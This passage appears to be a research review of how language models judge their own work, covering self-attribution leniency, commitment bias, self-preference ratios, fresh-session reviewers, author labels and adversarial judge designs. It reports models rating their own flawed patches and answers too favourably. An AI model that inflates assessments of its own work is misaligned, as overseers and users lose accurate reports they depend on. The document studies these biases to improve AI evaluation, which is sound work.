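For Qwen3-4B-Base, agreement on a test of general requests rose from 0.63 to 0.73. If all the responses had the same average gap, that gap would have fallen from about 1.8 points to 1.3. A version trained with only the reinforcement-learning phase reached 0.68 after about 5,000 prompts.

The gains carried over to judges that weren't used in training. On the same test, agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.59 to 0.67, and agreement with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 0.65 to 0.71. The team also found improvement with Llama-3-8B-Base. The untrained models already predicted scores better than chance, so the researchers think training mostly brought out an existing ability.

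As with other calibration measures, a model could do fairly well by forecasting the judge's usual score every time. The trained model did better than that, since its forecasts stayed fairly accurate for very high and very low scores, where the untrained model's forecasts got worse. But the trained model's answers also changed during training, and the scores of some new answers may have been easier to predict.

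Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the trained model to rate the same answers in a new context, so they can't tell whether an answer's position in the conversation still made the model lenient. They did one training run per condition, and all the judges were language models, which may share mistakes about what is correct. They also describe methods that use questions with known answers. One of these, RLCR, rewards a model for answering correctly and for estimating its probability of success accurately, as measured by the Brier score. This is closer to the self-assessment a coding agent needs.

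### Which explanation fits best?

Khullar and colleagues compare this leniency to commitment bias in people, who may keep investing in a failing project because they started it. The coding results fit this explanation fairly well. Models inflated their ratings most when they had written the patch themselves and it appeared in their own turn. They were not especially lenient towards their own patches in a new context, or towards most other models' patches placed in their own turn.

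In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models rated every option in a multiple-choice question, picked one, and then rated the options again. They rated the option they had picked higher the second time. On invented questions with no correct option, they became highly confident in their choice after making it, although they had no new evidence for it.

A lack of correction examples in training better explains why a model never starts to check than why it gives a lenient rating when asked for one. Khullar and colleagues found leniency even in models trained to reason, where Tsui found almost no blind spot. Tsui also got a large effect from planted errors that the models hadn't made, while Khullar and colleagues usually got a small one from planted patches by other models. The explicit request for a rating is a plausible reason for the difference.

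Models may also be lenient because they anchor on the context. Mazaheri and Mazaheri show that an earlier exchange can move a model's threshold even when the model didn't write the answer it is checking. This could add to the leniency in a long coding session with many reviews and repairs. But anchoring alone would raise a model's ratings of other models' patches about as much as its ratings of its own, and Khullar and colleagues didn't find that.

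Commitment therefore fits the lenient ratings best, but it describes the pattern without explaining what produces it. Song suggests that a fresh session avoids the blind spot by making the model's work look like someone else's, though he didn't measure this directly.

How much a fault-finding instruction could help inside the same conversation depends on which of these effects causes the leniency. If the model doesn't start checking, a neutral request for a verdict may be enough. If the conversation has lowered the model's threshold for accepting an answer, a strict instruction could raise it again, perhaps too far. The strictest instruction that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tried raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false alarms by 12.3 points. If commitment inflates the model's ratings of wrong answers more than right ones, as the disputed AUROCs suggest, a stricter threshold can't make those ratings better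 at separating the two. The instruction would have to lower the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones. Khullar and colleagues tested only neutral wording, so their results don't show whether an instruction to find faults would do this.

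## Does a separate judge running the same model do better?

If a model is lenient because an answer appears in its own turn, having a separate judge assess the answer in a new context might help. Song tested this on longer pieces of work than the patches Khullar and colleagues used.

### Fresh sessions and second looks

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received one planted error of each of five types: a false fact, a contradiction, something unsuited to its intended setting, something readers would misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one error made a function that counts business days include Saturdays.

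The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. A program compared its findings with the planted errors by location, wording and type. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Reviewer | Findings per piece | Precision | Recall | F1 |
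|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original prompt | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh-session review beat the second same-session review (p = 0.004, after correction for three comparisons). It did not reliably beat a single same-session review (p = 0.26) or a fresh review that included the original prompt (p = 0.057).

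In the paper's first version, Song claimed an advantage over all three, based only on tests of the first run. He later excluded one run of the single same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. If he had kept that run, all three differences would have been significant.

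The F1 scores varied a great deal between runs:

| Run | Fresh session | Same session, one review | Fresh session, with prompt | Same session, second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2% | 25.7% | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 28.6% | 20.8% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 23.7% | Excluded | 26.9% | 23.9% |

The fresh session scored 18.5 points higher than the second same-session review in run 1, 2.5 points higher in run 2, and 0.2 points lower in run 3. About nine tenths of its average lead comes from run 1. The fresh session's score fell by 12 points between runs 1 and 2, although the pieces and the prompt were the same. That drop is larger than any gap between the conditions' average scores, so Song's description of the result as robust seems too strong.

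A second review in the same session did no better than the first. In run 1 it scored 7 points lower, which could be chance (p = 0.107). Fewer of its findings matched planted errors, but it produced about as many findings as the first review, which counts against Song's suggestion that a second review adds noise. The second review also had access to the first, while the fresh-session review didn't. Giving the first review's findings to a fresh session would show whether the problem was the old session or the findings themselves.

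Language is another possible cause. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the work itself, and the fresh ones were in English. Song notes that the model may reason better in English, but also that his matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. The comparison between the two fresh conditions is cleaner because they share a language, and the original prompt brought no benefit in that comparison.

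It is also unclear how much the same-session condition resembled a real conversation. Song writes that every review ran in a subprocess with its own context window. If the same-session reviewers received the history as pasted text, the work may not have been in the model's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency. The experiment could then understate the benefit of a new context.

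### What a new context leaves in place

A judge that runs the same model in a new context still has the same gaps in its knowledge as the author and may misread a task in the same way. It may also show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models, perhaps because it prefers its own style. Unlike self-attribution bias, self-preference can occur even when nothing in the context implies who wrote the answer.

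Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers therefore count how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse. To control for guessing, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* subtracts the rate at which the judge chooses another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts the remainder as self-preference.

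Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This reduction reflects how the old measure worked more than the size of the bias. A judge that couldn't tell which answer was right would choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the old measure would count every such choice as self-preference.

The remainder was larger in larger models. These are the results for one model family, Qwen2.5, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The third column is the second minus the excess.

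| Model size (parameters) | Prefers its own wrong answer | Prefers another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |

Each row covers only 50 to 173 questions, and the models are old by late 2026. On other tests, some models had no excess, and GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior news summary when it had written the summary than when another model had. Asking the judge to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably help, and often increased the excess in Qwen models.

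The third column matters at least as much as the last for self-assessment. On questions these models had got wrong, they chose another model's wrong answer over the correct one 43% to 51% of the time. Even a judge with no self-preference would be of little use on those questions, where self-assessment is most needed.

One might expect precise criteria to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with two benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests. Twelve models judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the researchers compared their mistakes on their own answers and on other developers' models' answers:

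self-preference ratio = share of failed criteria wrongly passed in own answers ÷ same share in unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models. On IFEval, only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5 wasn't one of them (1.5, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.5).

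GPT-5's ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is because it comes from dividing by a very small rate. GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate overall, so it seldom passed a failing program from another developer's model.

GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot, since it fails mainly on hard problems. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping answers according to how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it could be measured. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 among the answers that were hardest to judge, which weakens the result for that model.

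This control doesn't rule out a shared misunderstanding. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a problem, writes a program that fits the misreading, and then misreads the problem the same way when judging. It would pass its own faulty program and reject one with a different fault, even if it had no preference for its own work. The groups reflect average difficulty for twelve judges, so they don't account for GPT-5's particular misunderstandings. A new context removes neither favouritism nor a repeated misreading, so someone who depends on the verdict has the same problem either way.

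Self-preference can change a model's score when the criteria are matters of opinion. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its usual strictness would predict. The reference was a majority vote of five models, not doctors' verdicts. On IFEval, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. More reasoning effort didn't reduce it. Using such a panel is no longer self-assessment, but it is an option when a model's own mistakes are the concern.

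### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison, so a judge couldn't recognise its own phrasing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

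Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores, by as much as 1.09 points. But most judges also rated those models' selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the preference fell to 0.18 points. It fell almost to zero when they left out two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time.

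In a second experiment, the prompt labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

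This effect is close in size to what Khullar and colleagues measured, though it seems to contradict their finding that a stated author matters little. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, while the half point out of ten that Khullar and colleagues treat as the upper end for most models is about 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the overall score shifted by only 0.20 on a ten-point scale, or about 2% of the range. The "own" label doesn't always raise ratings, since it lowered those for feasibility.

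The tasks probably explain some of the remaining difference. A set of story elements has no correct score, so the label can sway a judge's score, whereas a patch either works or doesn't. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, where verdicts could be right or wrong, changing the stated author hardly affected accuracy. Chae and colleagues say they don't know whether their effect extends to tasks with checkable answers.

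The study's labels changed scores by about the same amount regardless of who had actually made the selection. An "other" label may therefore act much like a harsh tone, lowering scores without helping the judge tell good answers from bad ones, but the study had no right answers to test this against. A separate judge can avoid this effect if the prompt doesn't mention an author. In a comparison of neutral and fault-finding wording, "find the problems in this other model's answer" would change both the tone and the stated author.

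### What the judge has to see

A checker in the original conversation can see the user's requirements, the documents the model read and the results of any tools, but a separate judge sees only what someone passes on. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026) measured the effect of this difference by changing what a judge saw while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same.

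In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with a set of claims that people had checked against source documents. Without the documents, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the documents, the range was 0.775 to 0.795. Giving any of the judges the documents improved accuracy far more than switching to a more expensive judge, even though the most expensive one cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

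More material wasn't always better:

- The most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of the recall that the judge had with all of it.
- Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points.
- A plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.
- A correct reference summary, placed beside a news article, removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, perhaps because the judge treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors.

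Stating the requirements reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, while showing the user's question neither improved detection nor reduced false complaints. Song also found no benefit from showing the original prompt. Both results probably depend on the kind of error. A reader needs to know what the user asked for to spot an unmet requirement, but not to spot a contradiction in a tutorial.

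An uninformed judge can also make answers worse if a model acts on its complaints. In one experiment, two small models revised answers that had to satisfy a list of constraints. The share of constraints satisfied fell from 84% to 70% after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen any of the task. Telling the models only to revise raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving them an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. Kumar and colleagues report nearly as much damage in a less extreme condition, where the judge saw the user's request without the constraints.

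The judge in these revision experiments was a different model from the author, so the results concern the information given to a separate judge rather than self-assessment. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, committed to 83 predictions before their runs. Of the 81 they tested, 50 had effects in the predicted direction and only 32 had effects that reached the size they had set. The benefit of showing the source is large and appears with all three judges, so it is much better supported than the more detailed recommendations.

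Song's own paper is a small example of the limits of a fresh session. Fresh sessions that reviewed the draft found 25 errors, including wrong or invented author names in 7 of its 15 references. But the first published version still attributed figures to Tsui that don't appear in Tsui's paper. More sessions could not reliably catch that mistake unless one of them had Tsui's paper to check.

### Should the judge see how the author worked?

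A separate judge could also receive the author's account of its work, such as a list of the checks it claims to have made. In the restaurant study, Chen and colleagues found that longer accounts led judges to reject more correct recommendations when the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, though one might expect a reassuring account to make judges lenient. They also ran the test with labeled reviews.

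The table shows what share of correct recommendations each of three judges rejected. The "full account" is a claim that the assistant checked every requirement and then double-checked one.

| Judge | Unlabeled reviews, no account | Unlabeled reviews, full account | Labeled reviews, no account | Labeled reviews, full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
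| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Labels removed many of the false alarms, but the account still added 25 to 40 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. It had little effect on the other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, when the reviews had labels. Most of the increase in false alarms came from replacing a short summary with a detailed walkthrough. Adding the double-check made little further difference, so length alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

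For wrong recommendations, the double-check falsely confirmed the requirement that the restaurant failed. The judges still caught at least 94.7% of wrong recommendations in every condition. But they could always see the evidence against the restaurant, so this doesn't show how judges would respond to a false account of a fault they couldn't see.

When the reviews were unlabeled, about 60% of the judges' stated reasons for false alarms were that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. With labels, that reason disappeared, and about half of the remaining reasons were that no review positively confirmed a requirement. A long list of claimed checks seems to give some judges more claims to find unproven.

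The effect of the author's account appears to depend on where the model reads it. The model is lenient in the original conversation, where the account surrounds an answer it treats as its own, but in a separate judge's prompt the account reads as someone else's claims. However, Chen and colleagues told their judges, correctly, that the recommendations came from another assistant. They did not test how a model reacts to an account it wrote itself.

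It is probably safest to give a separate judge the requirements and the relevant evidence, with each piece labeled, and leave out the author's assurances. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the author's account for judges that prove sensitive to it. Actual test results can be included because they are evidence about the answer, not just a claim to have checked it.

### A judge that is both separate and adversarial

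The fault-finding reviewer in the study by Kaddour and colleagues combined a new context with adversarial wording, and it gave lower estimates without clearly becoming better at telling good patches from bad. The restaurant study used a milder version of this combination, telling the judge that it was an independent reviewer, that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and that it should verify claims before deciding. Even when they saw no account of the work, the five judges together rejected 39% of correct recommendations when the reviews had no labels. Chen and colleagues didn't try a neutral prompt, so it's unclear whether the wording contributed to these rejections.

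Fault-finding wording may help less with a separate judge than in the original conversation. If the new context has already removed the model's leniency toward its own answers, a harsh instruction may mostly add false alarms.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a more elaborate kind of adversarial judge. In Wahi's view, a single judge has to gather facts, make the case for the work, make the case against it and decide, and tends to settle on whichever case comes more naturally. For the judges Wahi had used, that was the favourable one. The proposal gives each job to a separate role with its own prompt:

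1. **Examiner.** Lists facts about the code, such as which errors it handles and what its tests cover, without scoring it.
2. **Advocate.** Argues for the highest score that those facts support.
3. **Challenger.** Argues for a low score by pointing to specific defects.
4. **Adjudicator.** Checks the Challenger's claims against the list of facts, weighs both arguments, and writes its reasons before its scores.

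Unlike an ordinary critic, the Challenger leaves the severity of a defect to fixed rules. For example, a confirmed critical failure limits the robustness score to 2 out of 5, however well the Advocate argues.

For the function that computes a mean, the Examiner would record that the code divides by the length of the list and has no branch for an empty list. The Advocate could praise the code's simplicity. The Challenger would report that the function crashes on an empty list, and once the Adjudicator had confirmed this from the Examiner's record, the function could score no more than 2 for robustness.

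Unlike a plain instruction to find faults, this design requires one role to argue that the answer is good and the Adjudicator to confirm a complaint before it counts. Both requirements could reduce false alarms. But if the Adjudicator wrongly confirms a defect, the fixed limits turn a small mistake into a large loss of points. If the same model plays all four roles, it could also repeat the same misreading in each.

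Wahi acknowledges not having run the full design, so there is no evidence that it works better than one critical prompt, or even one neutral prompt. Wahi also warns that the design needs four calls instead of one, and that debate between models can increase confidence without increasing accuracy. A useful test would include a single fault-finding judge with the same total budget, and another that also applies the fixed limits. If the second judge did as well as all four roles together, the limits would explain the result, rather than the argument between the Advocate and the Challenger.
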